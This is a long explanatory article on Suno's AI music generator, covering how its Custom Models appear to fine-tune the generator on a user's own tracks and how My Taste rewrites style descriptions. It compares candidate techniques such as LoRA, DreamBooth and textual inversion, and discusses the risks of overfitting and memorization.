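# Suno's Custom Models and My Taste: Personalized Music Generation Since v5.5

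## How Suno turns a request into a song

Suno is an online service that generates complete songs, with lyrics, singing and instruments, from a written description. Four former colleagues from the financial technology company Kensho founded it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2022. By February 2026 it had more than 100 million users and 2 million paying subscribers, according to *Suno*, Tianshi's company profile for the investor Contrary.

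On 26 March 2026 Suno released v5.5 of its music generator, along with features meant to make the output more personal. Mikey Shulman, Suno's co-founder and chief executive, announced them in *Suno v5.5* (2026). Custom Models let paying subscribers tune v5.5 on tracks they have made and uploaded, so that the songs it generates sound more like theirs. My Taste, which is open to everyone, builds a record of a user's favourite genres and moods. Suno's *Introducing v5.5* (2026) explains that this record is applied whenever the user clicks the Magic Wand, a button that expands a short style description into a detailed one. The v6 models replaced v5.5 in September 2026, and both features moved to them, according to the independent *Suno Guide*.

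Suno has published no technical report on its generator, as Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) note in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*. Most of what outsiders know comes from interviews with Shulman. The fullest is Sequoia Capital's May 2026 podcast *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, which gives only as much detail as a podcast allows. Research on comparable systems shows how each step can work, though Suno's version may differ.

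### One request, two texts

The Sequoia Capital interviewer asked what happens when somebody requests an upbeat '90s hip-hop track about a road trip. According to Shulman, Suno splits the request in two and passes "road trip" to large language models, text generators like those behind ChatGPT, which write the lyrics. Shulman expects the first attempt not to match what the user wanted, because the request leaves out nearly everything about the trip, but the user can try again.

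Suno expands "'90s hip-hop", the cue for the sound, into a longer set of genre and style cues that the music model can use. Shulman gave no example, but the cues might include boom-bap drums, a chopped soul sample and a relaxed male rap vocal. The music model then produces audio from the lyrics and the style cues together.

Suno's Simple mode has a single box for the whole request. Its Advanced mode, which Minvielle walks through in *How to Make a Song with Suno*, lets the user write the lyrics and choose the style separately. The style description goes in the Styles box and sets the song's genre, mood, instruments and production. The user chooses which music model will process the two texts from a menu at the top right of the Create form. A standard generation uses 10 credits and returns two songs, so the free plan's 50 credits a day are enough for ten songs.

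A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. Training adjusts them, and they then stay fixed until someone trains the model again. Conditioning means steering a model through its inputs without changing its weights. For example, the same weights can produce hip-hop for one person and a waltz for another because the text of their requests differs. Text is the most common condition, but lyrics, a melody or an existing recording can also serve as one.

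### Predicting compressed sound

Suno's founders first thought that generating music would be too hard. Shulman told Sequoia Capital they had estimated that it would take a couple of orders of magnitude more computing power and model size than they could expect to have. The difficulty is the amount of data in audio. Suno works with audio at 48,000 measurements a second, so a song of three and a half minutes contains about 10 million numbers for each channel. Shulman says the estimate was right, and that the company succeeded because it found a way to compress audio far more efficiently than anyone there had expected.

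Suno has not said how its compression works. The usual tool is a neural audio codec, which Kyutai's *Neural audio codecs* calls the de facto standard for getting audio into and out of language models. A codec's encoder turns sound into a short sequence of code numbers, called tokens, and its decoder turns the tokens back into sound. Modrzejewski and colleagues give figures for MusicGen, an openly available music generator from Meta. Its codec cuts each second of audio into 50 frames and describes each frame with four tokens. Each token is the number of an entry in a table of 2,048. The first token gives the closest match to the frame, the second corrects the error left by the first, and the third and fourth correct what remains.

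MusicGen therefore needs 200 tokens for a second of music instead of 32,000 measurements. At that rate, a three-and-a-half-minute song takes 42,000 tokens, which is long, but text-generation methods can handle it. Suno has not published its token rate.

Autoregression is the method of generating such a sequence in order, predicting each token from the ones before it. If u₁ to uₙ are the tokens of a song and c is the condition (here the lyrics and the style description), the model gives the whole song the probability

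p(u₁, …, uₙ | c) = p(u₁ | c) × p(u₂ | u₁, c) × … × p(uₙ | u₁, …, uₙ₋₁, c)

To make a song, the computer calculates a probability for each possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The decoder then converts the finished sequence to sound. Because the picks are random, the same request can produce two quite different songs.

Diffusion, the main alternative, works on the whole excerpt at once. It starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the text, until music is left.

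Shulman has given two reasons for choosing autoregression. In Amplify Partners' *How to Build AI That Creates Music, with Suno CEO, Mikey Shulman* (2025), Shulman argued that working "bit by bit" tends to make more interesting music, but conceded that the theory behind this is thin. In what Shulman called the cartoon version, autoregression gives beautiful music that seems badly recorded, while diffusion gives great-sounding elevator music. The other reason, which Shulman gave to Sequoia Capital, was that Suno wanted songs of three minutes or more that tell a story, when most early systems made clips of 10 or 12 seconds. Suno accepted poorer sound to get them. Shulman admits that for a long time the audio was so bad that anyone could recognise a Suno song within one second.

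The best available comparison is in *Auto-Regressive vs Flow-Matching*, where Tal, Kreuk and Adi (2025) trained both kinds of model from scratch on the same 20,000 or so hours of music, using similar networks of 400 million weights. (Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion.) The two were comparable in quality, with a slight edge for autoregression. Autoregression also followed timed instructions such as chord progressions more accurately, while flow matching was faster in most settings and better suited to editing. These results mildly support Shulman's preference for autoregression, but the gap is much smaller than the simplified account suggests.

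The argument from length holds up less well today. Modrzejewski and colleagues list flow-matching systems that now generate full songs, including DiffRhythm, which produces up to 4 minutes 45 seconds of music in only seconds. They also describe newer hybrids, in which a language model plans the song in outline and a diffusion or flow model fills in the acoustic detail. Suno may also be a hybrid. Stewart (2026), in *How AI Music Works*, writes that it "appears to" combine autoregression with diffusion-based upscaling, which adds fine detail to a rougher recording. Suno has not confirmed this, and Shulman's account predates v6, so the safest reading is that autoregression was at the core of the models up to v5.5.

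### No list of notes or instruments

Suno deliberately built its model without preset musical knowledge, such as the twelve notes of the Western scale or a catalogue of instruments. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that a model given twelve tones will only ever produce those twelve, and a model given 200 instruments will only ever produce those sounds. Suno's model has no separate category for vocals either. It learns from recordings, and anything it reproduces about scales, drums or singing comes from regularities in them.

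As evidence, Shulman cites users who have made trap with a sitar, country with the booming bass of the 808 drum machine, and microtonal music, which uses pitches between the usual twelve. These are anecdotes, but they show that the system doesn't have the hard limit a fixed list would impose.

Even without a list, a model can have strong tendencies, which depend on its training data. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* describes source code, obtained by a hacker, that points to millions of songs and lyrics from those services and several stock music libraries. A collection that large presumably contains far more conventional pop than microtonal music. This is consistent with Shulman's assessment that Suno is very good at country and pop, perhaps because they are more formulaic. In genres where Suno is weaker, he says, it makes a lot of bad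 music and some amazing songs.

Training on recordings makes personalization easier, because nobody has to write down a musician's style as notes, chords or instrument settings first. The drawback is that whatever the model learns about a style is spread across its weights, so there is no labelled setting for, say, "this person's guitar tone" that Suno could turn up.

Shulman also says that the models are "pretty small" and that music "is really not a scale problem", whereas language models have improved steadily with more size and data. One reason is that language models have benchmarks with right answers, where scale is an efficient way to raise scores, and music has none. The other is speed, since a smaller model returns a song sooner. Shulman gave no figure for the models' size. The language model that plans songs in Qwen-Music, a published system, has 3 billion weights, but it is not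 known how Suno's models compare.

### Training on everybody's choices

Songs have no right answers to train on, so Suno relies on what people prefer. Each request returns two songs, which lets the company collect comparisons. Shulman told Amplify Partners that when the model rates two songs as equally good and a person picks one, the choice contains information the model lacked. By the time of the Sequoia Capital interview, Suno was feeding such data back into its models through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that adjusts a model's weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. Shulman credits the data with much of Suno's edge and says the company could not have developed its techniques without so much of it.

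Suno has not published its formula. The standard one, as Modrzejewski and colleagues set it out, trains the model to maximise

average of r(x, c) − β × KL(new model ‖ old model)

Here x is a song, c is the request, and r(x, c) is a score learned from people's ratings or choices. The KL term measures how far the model's outputs have drifted from what they were before this training, and β weights the penalty for that drift.

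The score depends on the song and the request, but not on the listener. Suppose that, for the road-trip request, 70 listeners in 100 prefer a polished mix and 30 prefer a dusty, lo-fi one, and that the old model makes each half the time. A score fitted to those choices in the usual way rates the polished mix higher by the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. With β at 1, ideal training would produce a model that makes the polished mix 70% of the time. With β at 0.5, it would do so about 84% of the time. The 30% of listeners who prefer lo-fi would then get it in only about 16% of songs, though each of them would want it every time.

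The numbers are invented, but Modrzejewski and colleagues do warn that preference training can reduce the variety of a model's output. Researchers also commonly pool listeners' judgments. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026), for example, merges four public collections of them to train a single ranking model. Shulman acknowledges that tastes differ, and told the interviewer that the two of them would not agree on every song. Suno may well have ways of preserving minority tastes in its training, but the measure Shulman mentions for comparing models is people's overall preference for one over another, perhaps by 10% or 15%. Even that turns out to be a poor guide to how much users like a new release.

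Preference training should make the base model, which all users share, better at pleasing users as a group, but it does not enable the model to distinguish between individual users.

### The text and the model

The lo-fi listener can easily fix this by typing "lo-fi" into the Styles box, which changes c and therefore every probability in the sequence, but not the weights. My Taste automates this sort of correction. Suno's *My Taste* states that when the feature is on, the Magic Wand produces a style description that reflects the user's listening and creation habits. Lyrics can be personalized in a similar way. Suno's *Lyrics improvements on Web* (2026) introduced a "lyricist", a saved set of examples of a user's own lyrics that helps Suno write similar new ones. Both features personalize the text that goes into the model. As far as Suno's documentation indicates, two people who sent the same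 lyrics and finished style description to the same base model, with no other inputs, would have the same chances of getting any particular song.

The other way to personalize the music is to change the model that processes the text. Fine-tuning does this by training an existing model further on a small set of examples, which changes its weights or adds new ones. Suno describes a Custom Model as a personalized version of the base model, trained on at least six of the user's tracks. This suggests some kind of fine-tuning, though the company has not said which kind. After fine-tuning, the same lyrics and style description lead to different probabilities and therefore different music.

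The best route for a given trait depends largely on whether the user can describe it. "Lo-fi" is easy to type, but a producer whose snare always lands a few hundredths of a second late may have no name for the habit, or may not have noticed it. The producer's style descriptions will therefore leave it out, but every uploaded track will contain it.

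## How Custom Models tune the generator on a user's own tracks

Custom Models are meant for people like the producer with the late snare, who can upload recordings of a sound instead of describing it.

### Making a Custom Model

Suno's *Custom Models in v5.5* describes how Pro and Premier subscribers can create a model from their own songs. The subscriber selects Create Custom Model from the model menu on the Create form, then uploads at least six songs, individually or in a batch with Bulk Upload. They must own the rights to every song. After uploading, they select Create Custom Model again and wait two to five minutes. The new model then appears in the model menu beside Suno's own, and the user writes lyrics and style descriptions for it as usual. Each user can have up to three private Custom Models and cannot share them with other users.

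The instructions set no maximum number of tracks and no required length, but Suno's *What's New in v5.5* says the tracks should be "made outside of Suno". This makes technical sense because songs made with Suno already reflect the base model's patterns, so training on them would mostly reinforce what the model already does. Suno does not say whether it checks where the tracks were made.

Feld (2026) also reports, in *Suno Custom Models Review*, that users cannot add tracks to a finished Custom Model or give some tracks more weight, so to change anything they have to delete the model and build another. This would make sense if Suno runs one short training job and saves the result.

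Suno has not disclosed what happens during those two to five minutes. Its release note for v5.5 uses "train", its help page on the release uses "tune", and *What's new in v6?* describes the feature as a way to "Fine-tune v6 on your own tracks". All three terms suggest that Suno changes or adds weights, but companies use them loosely in product descriptions, and several quite different techniques could produce a personal model from six songs.

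### Making six songs more probable

To fine-tune the base model, a computer plays it the user's tracks in token form and adjusts some numbers so that the tokens that really come next get higher probabilities. If uₖ,ᵢ is the i-th token of track k, and cₖ is that track's lyrics and style description, training looks for the values of θ that minimise

L(θ) = − Σₖ Σᵢ log p_θ(uₖ,ᵢ | uₖ,₁, …, uₖ,ᵢ₋₁, cₖ)

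where θ stands for whichever numbers training may change. Suppose the base model gives a certain token a probability of 5%. That token adds 3.0 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 20%, it adds only 1.6.

The base model usually places the snare on the beat, so it gives low probabilities to tokens that contain a late one. The uploaded tracks have a late snare in nearly every bar, and tuning on each track raises those probabilities, so the custom model generates late snares more often.

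The formula also needs a cₖ for each track, but Suno asks users only for songs in its instructions. Suno must therefore either work out lyrics and style descriptions from the audio or train without them. If it works them out, this labelling may take up part of the wait.

Most of the candidate techniques share this goal and differ in their choice of θ. (A diffusion model would learn to remove noise from the tracks instead of predicting their tokens, but the same choice arises.)

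### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning, θ is every weight in the model. This gives training the most freedom, and neither having only six tracks nor using a small base model rules it out. But each Custom Model is then a complete copy. If Suno's model had 3 billion weights, like the planner in Qwen-Music, each copy would take up 6 gigabytes at two bytes a weight, and a user with three Custom Models would need 18 gigabytes. Suno could afford the storage, but it would have to load a different 6-gigabyte model whenever a different user asked for a song. Full fine-tuning on very little data can also damage what the model had learned about all other music, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

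An adapter avoids most of this. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each matrix of weights W and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

A 1,024-by-1,024 matrix has 1,048,576 weights. At rank 8, A is 8 by 1,024 and B is 1,024 by 8, so training adjusts only 16,384 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many. The product of A and B is still a full 1,024-by-1,024 matrix of corrections. However, A reduces the layer's 1,024 inputs to eight numbers, and B turns those eight numbers into an adjustment to the layer's output, so the adapter can change the output in only eight independent directions. B normally starts at zero, so the tuned model starts out identical to the base model and moves away from it gradually.

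If the ratio of one to 64 held across a model of 3 billion weights, the adapter would have about 47 million weights and take up 94 megabytes. The computer could keep one copy of the base model loaded for everybody and swap in the adapter each request needed. *Small Is Enough* (2026) describes this arrangement for a system that rewrites AI-edited prose in a person's own style. The system keeps the base weights frozen and stores only an adapter for each user. Its formula, W′ = W + (α/r)BA, includes an extra factor, α/r, where r is the rank and α controls the adapter's strength.

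### DreamBooth and textual inversion

Two other techniques come from image generation, where people wanted a model to draw a particular dog after seeing three to five photographs of it. Both tie the examples to a special word or phrase.

Textual inversion teaches the model a new word without changing any of its weights. A model converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before using it. Textual inversion searches for the embedding that best leads the model to reproduce the examples when the new word, written S*, appears in a neutral sentence such as "a recording of a S*". The user can then include S* in other requests. The embedding may be only a thousand or so numbers, so it takes very little storage. But because the model itself has not changed, the new word can only produce sounds the model could already make.

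DreamBooth pairs a rare existing word with an ordinary noun, as in "zyx guitar", and trains the network's weights to connect that phrase with the examples. The original method also includes a second loss that preserves the model's ability to generate other guitars, which keeps every guitar from resembling the examples. A developer can combine DreamBooth with LoRA, because DreamBooth determines how the examples are presented and LoRA determines which weights may change. Suno users never type a special word, but Suno could add one automatically when they pick a Custom Model.

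Plitsis, Kouzelis and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Personalization Methods in Text to Music Generation*, were the first to try textual inversion and DreamBooth on music. They started from AudioLDM, an open diffusion model that generates audio from text, and collected 32 "concepts" covering percussion instruments and beats, solo melodic instruments, and pieces for several instruments. Each concept had only five ten-second clips. They trained textual inversion for 150 steps and DreamBooth for 1,500 on a single consumer graphics card, with four clips in each step, so DreamBooth trained on each clip about 1,200 times.

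The team tested whether the tuned model could reproduce a concept and whether it could change that concept on request. For the second test, they wrote 20 prompts that altered the genre, recording conditions, accompaniment or background sounds. They scored the results with CLAP, a network that measures how similar two sounds are or how well a sound fits a text. They also used the Fréchet audio distance, which compares two sets of recordings and is lower when they are more alike.

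| Measure, with each method's basic settings | DreamBooth | Textual inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the training clips (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Fréchet audio distance (lower is better) | 12.37 | 17.17 |
| Match to the altered prompts (higher is better) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Listeners who found it closer to the reference | 58% | 24% |
| Listeners who found it closer to the prompt | 37% | 31% |

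The 34 listeners clearly preferred DreamBooth to textual inversion for resemblance, although the two methods had nearly equal similarity scores. Its lead on following prompts was small, and listeners chose neither clip in 24% of those answers. DreamBooth could also stay within five beats a minute of a concept's tempo, which textual inversion could not. Both methods sometimes got the scale right but missed the key, and neither matched the loudness of the training clips. Plitsis and colleagues concluded that such methods learn rhythm more easily than melody.

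These results favour changing the network over adding a word to its vocabulary, particularly for rhythmic habits like the late snare. But they come from a 2023 model and short clips, and most of the concepts were much simpler than a song. The experiment did not test whether a model can learn from six complete songs how a musician puts together verses, choruses, singing and changing arrangements.

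### A stored summary of the tracks

Suno could also personalize the output without any per-user training. An encoder, trained once for all users, would convert the uploaded tracks into a summary. Suno would save the summary and give it to the generator as an extra condition whenever the user selected the Custom Model.

Duan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *DiffSynth-Music*, show how this can work with a ten-second reference excerpt. Their generator is a transformer, a network in which each position in the song sends out a query, compares it with the "keys" of other positions and takes in a weighted mix of their "values". The system turns the reference excerpt into additional keys and values, so that the calculation at each layer becomes

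output = softmax(Q [K_song ; K_ref]ᵀ / √d) [V_song ; V_ref]

where the semicolons mean that one list follows the other and d is the length of a key. Every moment of the new song can then draw on the excerpt as well as on the rest of the song. The keys and values of the excerpt do not change during generation, so the computer calculates them once and reuses them at every step. Nothing would stop a service from saving them for the next day's songs too. Duan and colleagues trained the reference module on pairs drawn from about 60,000 recordings, but a new excerpt needs only one pass through it.

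Other systems accept references in a similar way. The open song generator in *YuE* (2025), for instance, can take a 30-second audio prompt. But one excerpt cannot show which of its features are the musician's habits. A late snare in a single clip might be specific to that song, whereas late snares in six songs suggest that the drummer usually plays that way. A summary of all six tracks could capture this habit, but only if the developer had trained the encoder to extract what the tracks share.

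### Tuning open models on a few songs

The nearest public equivalent to a Custom Model is a LoRA adapter for ACE-Step 1.5, an open song generator that people can run on their own computers. Gong, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *ACE-Step 1.5* that users can train an adapter on "just a few songs" to capture their own style. ACE-Step has a language model that plans the song and a diffusion transformer of about 2 billion weights that produces the sound. In blind comparisons, listeners ranked its general output between Suno v4.5 and v5, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a commercial system. However, Gong and colleagues report no experiment on the few-song adapters.

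ACE-Step's documentation gives a training time of one hour for eight songs on an RTX 3090, a graphics card for home computers. Its training tutorial uses a 13-track album by the Japanese musician NayutalieN and trains for 500 epochs, or complete passes through the album. For sets of 10 to 20 songs, it suggests roughly 800 epochs. Each track comes with its lyrics and, ideally, a caption, tempo and key. The tutorial recommends correcting automatic lyric transcriptions by hand and warns that ACE-Step's language model generates made-up tempos and keys. Suno would have to label tracks automatically and accept some errors.

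The same tutorial recommends a newer kind of adapter, LoKr, which cuts training time from an hour to about five minutes. LoKr builds its corrections from a Kronecker product, an operation that replaces every number in one matrix with a scaled copy of another matrix. In the simplest case, two 32-by-32 matrices containing 2,048 numbers in total can generate corrections for the whole 1,024-by-1,024 matrix.

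ACE-Step generates audio by diffusion, while Suno chose autoregression, at least up to v5.5. The best evidence on adapters for an autoregressive model comes from *Exploring Adapter Design Tradeoffs for Low Resource Music Generation* by Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2025). They taught MusicGen two traditions it handled poorly, Hindustani classical music and Turkish makam, by inserting small trainable networks, a different kind of adapter from LoRA, into the frozen model. They tried adapters with 2 million to 70 million weights. About 40 million gave the best balance, and larger adapters made the music worse.

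The position of the adapters mattered even more. Adapters in MusicGen's final layers added ornaments and microtonal phrasing without disrupting the musical structure, but adapters in the middle layers often ruined the output with loud beeps or static. Mehta and colleagues suspect that the middle layers encode basic information about timbre, harmony and rhythm, and that they had too little data to retrain it safely. Yet they trained on 209 hours of Hindustani music and 157 hours of makam. Six songs of three and a half minutes total 21 minutes, about 1/450 of the smaller set.

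The comparison isn't entirely fair to Suno, because MusicGen had to learn traditions almost from scratch, whereas a user who uploads six indie rock songs is asking for a small shift within a genre the base model handles well. A musician who works in an unusual tuning or a rare tradition is closer to Mehta and colleagues' case, and can probably expect less from six tracks. Still, requiring many hours of audio would make the feature useless to most musicians. *MusGU+* (2026), a framework for judging music AI from a musician's point of view, gives its best rating for dataset size only to models that can learn from minutes to a few hours of audio, and notes that tens of hours are more than most musicians have recorded.

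### ElevenLabs' Music Finetunes

ElevenLabs, a company known mainly for synthetic voices, sells a feature much like Custom Models and documents it more fully. According to its *Music Finetunes*, a user can upload up to 50 tracks of 10 seconds to 10 minutes each, totaling no more than 250 minutes. One track is enough, as there is no six-track minimum. Creating the Finetune takes about 5 to 10 minutes, after which the user selects it and writes a prompt. The Finetune supplies the style, including instrumentation, production, rhythmic feel and any vocal style in the uploads, and the prompt sets the content, mood, tempo, language and structure.

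Michaelis explains in *Finetunes Music API, give your users a unique sonic identity* that a Finetune, like a Custom Model, is private to the user who made it. ElevenLabs also provides ready-made Finetunes for people with no tracks to upload, and its *Introducing Music Finetunes in ElevenCreative* lists 11 of them, including Afro House, 70s Cambodian Rock and a Mozart-style symphony. The company calls the process fine-tuning but, like Suno, does not identify the technique.

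Before ElevenLabs trains a Finetune, an outside company's system automatically screens every upload for copyright. If it finds copyrighted tracks, ElevenLabs rejects the Finetune and keeps the fee. The written rules forbid copyrighted music even when the uploader bought it, licensed it, distributes it or performs on it. They allow only original compositions that the uploader owns outright and nobody else has a claim to. Taken literally, the rules would exclude many artists' own albums, although the launch announcement invites people to upload "released songs". Large business customers can get permission to skip the screening for catalogues they fully own. Suno's instructions mention only that users must own the rights, but Feld reports that Suno also runs a copyright detector, which sometimes blocks tracks that belong to the user.

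ElevenLabs sells conditioning on a clip and learning from a collection as separate features, so it evidently sees a difference between them. ElevenLabs' *Eleven Music* describes the conditioning feature, Audio Reference, which lets the user attach a clip of up to about 30 seconds to guide one new song. ElevenLabs cautions that this may fail if the request is far from the clip, for example if somebody uploads jazz and asks for rap.

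### Which technique fits Suno

The known facts about Custom Models are that they need at least six tracks, are ready in two to five minutes, use small base models and move to v6 automatically. The table compares the candidates on cost, speed and what would happen when the base model changed.

| Technique | What Suno would store for each Custom Model | Speed | When the base model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
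| Full fine-tuning | A complete model, probably gigabytes | Minutes are possible with enough hardware | Suno must train again |
| LoRA or a similar adapter | Probably tens of megabytes | Minutes | Suno must normally train again |
| DreamBooth | A complete model, or an adapter if combined with LoRA | As for the method it is combined with | Suno must normally train again |
| Textual inversion | A few kilobytes | Minutes or less | Suno must normally train again |
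| Stored summary | The summary | Probably seconds, plus any processing of the uploads | The summary still works if the new model accepts it |

By ACE-Step's figure of eight songs an hour on an RTX 3090, training on six songs would take roughly 45 minutes. Gong and colleagues' generation times suggest that an A100, a data-centre chip, is about five times as fast, which would cut training to nine minutes. Switching to LoKr could reduce that to around one minute. Suno can use newer chips, or several at once, so a wait of two to five minutes is plenty for training an adapter, even with time for checking and labelling the uploads. The wait does not rule out full fine-tuning, because LoRA also has to run every track through the whole model and mainly saves memory and storage.

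Resource use is a better reason to favour an adapter. Shulman has said that Suno's models are small, which reduces the resources every option needs, but with more than 2 million subscribers who may each create three models, small adapters are still far easier to store and load than complete copies. Textual inversion would need even fewer resources, but it did worse in Plitsis and colleagues' tests and cannot add anything the base model cannot generate. A stored summary would take the fewest computing resources to create, but if Suno did nothing else, the wait and its repeated references to training would be hard to explain. LoRA or a similar adapter is therefore the most likely technique, perhaps with some conditioning as well, but this is an inference from resource use and speed.

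When Suno replaced v5.5 with v6, it did not ask people to rebuild their Custom Models. Suno's *v6 FAQ* says that existing ones will "automatically get upgraded so that v6 powers your model". An adapter would not normally work after such a change, because its numbers are corrections to particular weights and a new model has different weights. If v6 used matrices of 1,536 by 1,536 where v5.5 used 1,024 by 1,024, the old corrections would not fit. If the sizes matched, the eight directions that corresponded to something like "late snare, dry drums" in v5.5 would probably correspond to something else in a model trained separately.

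Finetunes made for ElevenLabs' Music v1 model, for example, do not work with Music v2, according to the company's documentation. The company told users to plan for the migration and will remove v1 on 31 January 2027.

Suno does not explain how the upgrade to v6 works, but it probably kept either the uploaded recordings or a summary of them that does not depend on the model, and used it to rebuild each Custom Model. This would be manageable even with many models. If users had made 100,000 (an invented figure) and each needed five minutes on one machine, 1,000 machines could rebuild them all in a little over eight hours. Suno could also wait to rebuild each one until its owner next used it.

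The inference could be wrong in two ways. Suno may have made v6 by training v5.5 further without changing its layout, so old adapters might still work, though perhaps less well. Or Custom Models may now work by conditioning the generator on reference recordings. In Simple mode, v6 accepts Suno songs, playlists and audio uploads as references in a single prompt, so Suno clearly has a way to feed several recordings to the generator. A v6 Custom Model could be a saved set of such references, although Suno still describes the feature as fine-tuning.

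The quality of the upgraded models would depend partly on what Suno kept. It could learn the late snare again from the original recordings, but if it had only a written description of the user's style, the new model would lose any habit the description left out. Users can no longer generate songs with the old version, but they can check for changes by comparing new songs with the v5.5 songs still in their libraries.

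### What six tracks can and cannot teach

Any method that trains on six songs risks overfitting, which means learning details that apply only to those songs. At MusicGen's token rate, six songs of three and a half minutes contain 252,000 tokens. The adapter in the earlier example has 47 million weights, or nearly 190 for each token. That is far too little data to determine the weights, so many different settings would fit the songs equally well, including some that store the songs instead of capturing the musician's style.

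The extreme case is memorization, where a model reproduces recognisable stretches of its training data. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) reviews the evidence that language, image and music models all do this. Duplicates in the training set make it worse, and a very specific caption from training can trigger it. Tuning on a few songs comes close to both conditions, because training repeats each track many times (hundreds in ACE-Step's tutorial) and a user may well request a song in much the same words that describe an upload.

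YuE's developers tested their model for memorization by giving it 30-second excerpts and lyrics from songs it had trained on. They used software that recognises cover versions to compare 1,200 of its outputs with 1,200 training songs. Even the closest matches were much less alike than a cover and its original. The result is encouraging for large models that take audio prompts, but it does not carry over to a model tuned on six songs, because YuE learned from a vast collection. Suno has not published a comparable test of Custom Models.

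In Plitsis and colleagues' experiments, overfitting appeared when DreamBooth also retrained the part of the model that processes text. Similarity to the training clips rose from 0.80 to 0.88, but the match to new prompts fell from 0.30 to 0.26. Mixing faint environmental sounds into the training clips instead improved both scores, to 0.84 and 0.33, probably because the background changed while the music stayed the same, which made exact recordings harder to memorize. Developers can also limit overfitting by stopping training earlier, using a smaller adapter or turning down its strength.

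Users influence the model mainly through their choice of tracks. If a musician uploads six slow piano ballads, all at 70 beats a minute, the model can't distinguish the harmonies, which are the musician's signature, from the tempo, which is a coincidence. It will learn both, and a request for an upbeat dance track may well produce a slow one full of piano. But a uniform set also gives the model six examples of each shared trait, so the resemblance should be strong as long as the user wants more ballads.

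If the user replaces three of the six ballads with drum and bass tracks, any trait that all six tracks share, such as a favourite chord change, still has six examples, but each genre has only three. If Suno labels the tracks accurately, the word "ballad" already accounts for the slow tempo, and the model can mainly learn what the label leaves out. The user could then ask for either genre and get the same chord change. Without good labels, the model learns that any request is about equally likely to lead to a ballad or to drum and bass, so it may jump between the two or produce an awkward mixture.

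Feld agrees, writing that ten to fifteen consistent tracks make a more useful Custom Model than thirty that cover three genres and four periods of production. Feld adds that mixing finished masters with rough demos gives a disappointing average, but presents no measurements, so this is a reviewer's rule of thumb. ElevenLabs is more concerned about small or repetitive sets, which it warns raise the risk of outputs that resemble particular tracks. It advises users to add variety if that happens and to narrow the set if the results sound generic.

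The two pieces of advice are compatible. The best set has one recognisable style but varies in everything else, such as tempo, key, melody and subject. Ten songs with the same band and production, some fast and some slow, would teach the model more than ten near-identical ones.

It is less clear how much a Custom Model learns about singing. Feld states that it does not learn a user's vocal identity, which Voices handles, but does not cite Suno for this. Suno's generator has no separate category for vocals, so a model trained on complete songs would normally learn some of the singer's vocal characteristics along with the sound of the instruments. Suno could prevent this by removing the vocals before training. If it does not, uploading only songs with the same singer would also make that voice hard to avoid, and a musician who wants different voices would do better to upload songs with several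 singers or no vocals.

Suno allows up to three Custom Models, so musicians who work in two or three distinct styles can build one for each style and choose between them in the model menu.

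## How My Taste rewrites style descriptions

A Custom Model needs a paid plan, at least six recordings and a few minutes of processing. My Taste needs only an account and some use of the service, because Suno builds the profile in the background.

### From habits to a description

According to Suno's instructions, the user types a few styles into the Styles box on the Create form, then clicks the Magic Wand at the top right of the box. The new description reflects the user's "listening and creation habits" if a setting called Style Augmentation is on. Suno does not explain whether Style Augmentation is a separate switch or part of My Taste. My Taste is on by default, and users can view, edit or disable it from the menu under their profile picture.

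Suno gives only a rough idea of what the profile contains. Shulman's announcement mentions genres and moods, Suno's release note adds "references" without explaining the word, and the v5.5 help page gives the genres someone uses most often as an example. None of these explains how far back the history goes or whether skipping a song counts against its genre. The instructions say My Taste learns what people enjoy "on Suno", so music they play elsewhere probably doesn't count. Someone who mostly listens to jazz but uses Suno only to make birthday songs may therefore get a profile based on the birthday songs.

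The documentation for v6 is less detailed. Suno's v6 FAQ explains what happened to Custom Models but does not mention My Taste. The independent *Suno Guide*, updated in December 2026, lists My Taste on every plan and describes the same wand. It also notes that Suno's price list now includes a paid feature called Magic Song Descriptions, which enhances style tags. According to the guide, this is probably the new name for Suno's general text expander from v4.5. Suno has not said whether the paid feature also covers the wand. If it does, free users have a profile but no way to apply it.

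### Why the model probably stays the same

Everything Suno documents about My Taste happens before the music model starts work. Suppose that a is what the user typed, T is the taste profile, s is a finished style description and ℓ is the lyrics. If the user accepts whatever the wand writes, the chance of getting a particular song is

p(song | a, ℓ, T) = Σₛ p(song | s, ℓ) × p(s | a, T)

where the sum runs over all the descriptions the wand might write. The first factor is the music model, which *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025) also describes as taking lyrics and style tags as its conditions. The second factor is the wand. The profile appears only there, so it can change which description the model receives but not how the model responds to it.

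Suno's pricing plans in spring 2026 support this reading. Free users had My Taste from the day it launched, although Suno's price list at the time limited them to v4.5-all and kept v5.5 for subscribers. Suno released v4.5-all in October 2025, five months before My Taste. Rewriting text works with any model that accepts text. If the profile acted inside the music model, Suno would have had to adapt v4.5-all as well as v5.5.

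However, according to the release note, v5.5 "powers" all three new features, including My Taste. That can't be literally true for free users, who had no access to v5.5, so it is probably loose wording for features that launched together. But subscribers may get something extra. Image researchers have built systems that personalize a generator without writing any text. *Premier* (2026) describes one, DrUM, which converts a user's earlier prompts into numbers and merges them with the current prompt inside the system.

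Outsiders could test whether My Taste works only through the wand by pasting the same lyrics and style description into two accounts with very different histories and generating a few dozen songs from each. If it does, the two sets should differ no more than two sets from the same account would.

If the profile acts only through words, it can't capture a habit as exact as the late snare. But the user can read the description, edit it, save it, or send it to a friend, who would get the same benefit without having the user's history.

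### One entry, two histories

Suppose two people each type "upbeat folk" and click the wand. The histories and descriptions here are invented, since Suno publishes no examples.

Ana has made a dozen bluegrass songs on Suno with banjo and fiddle. The wand generates this style description: "Upbeat folk with a fast bluegrass feel, banjo and fiddle trading solos, upright bass, close vocal harmonies, recorded live in a small room, cheerful."

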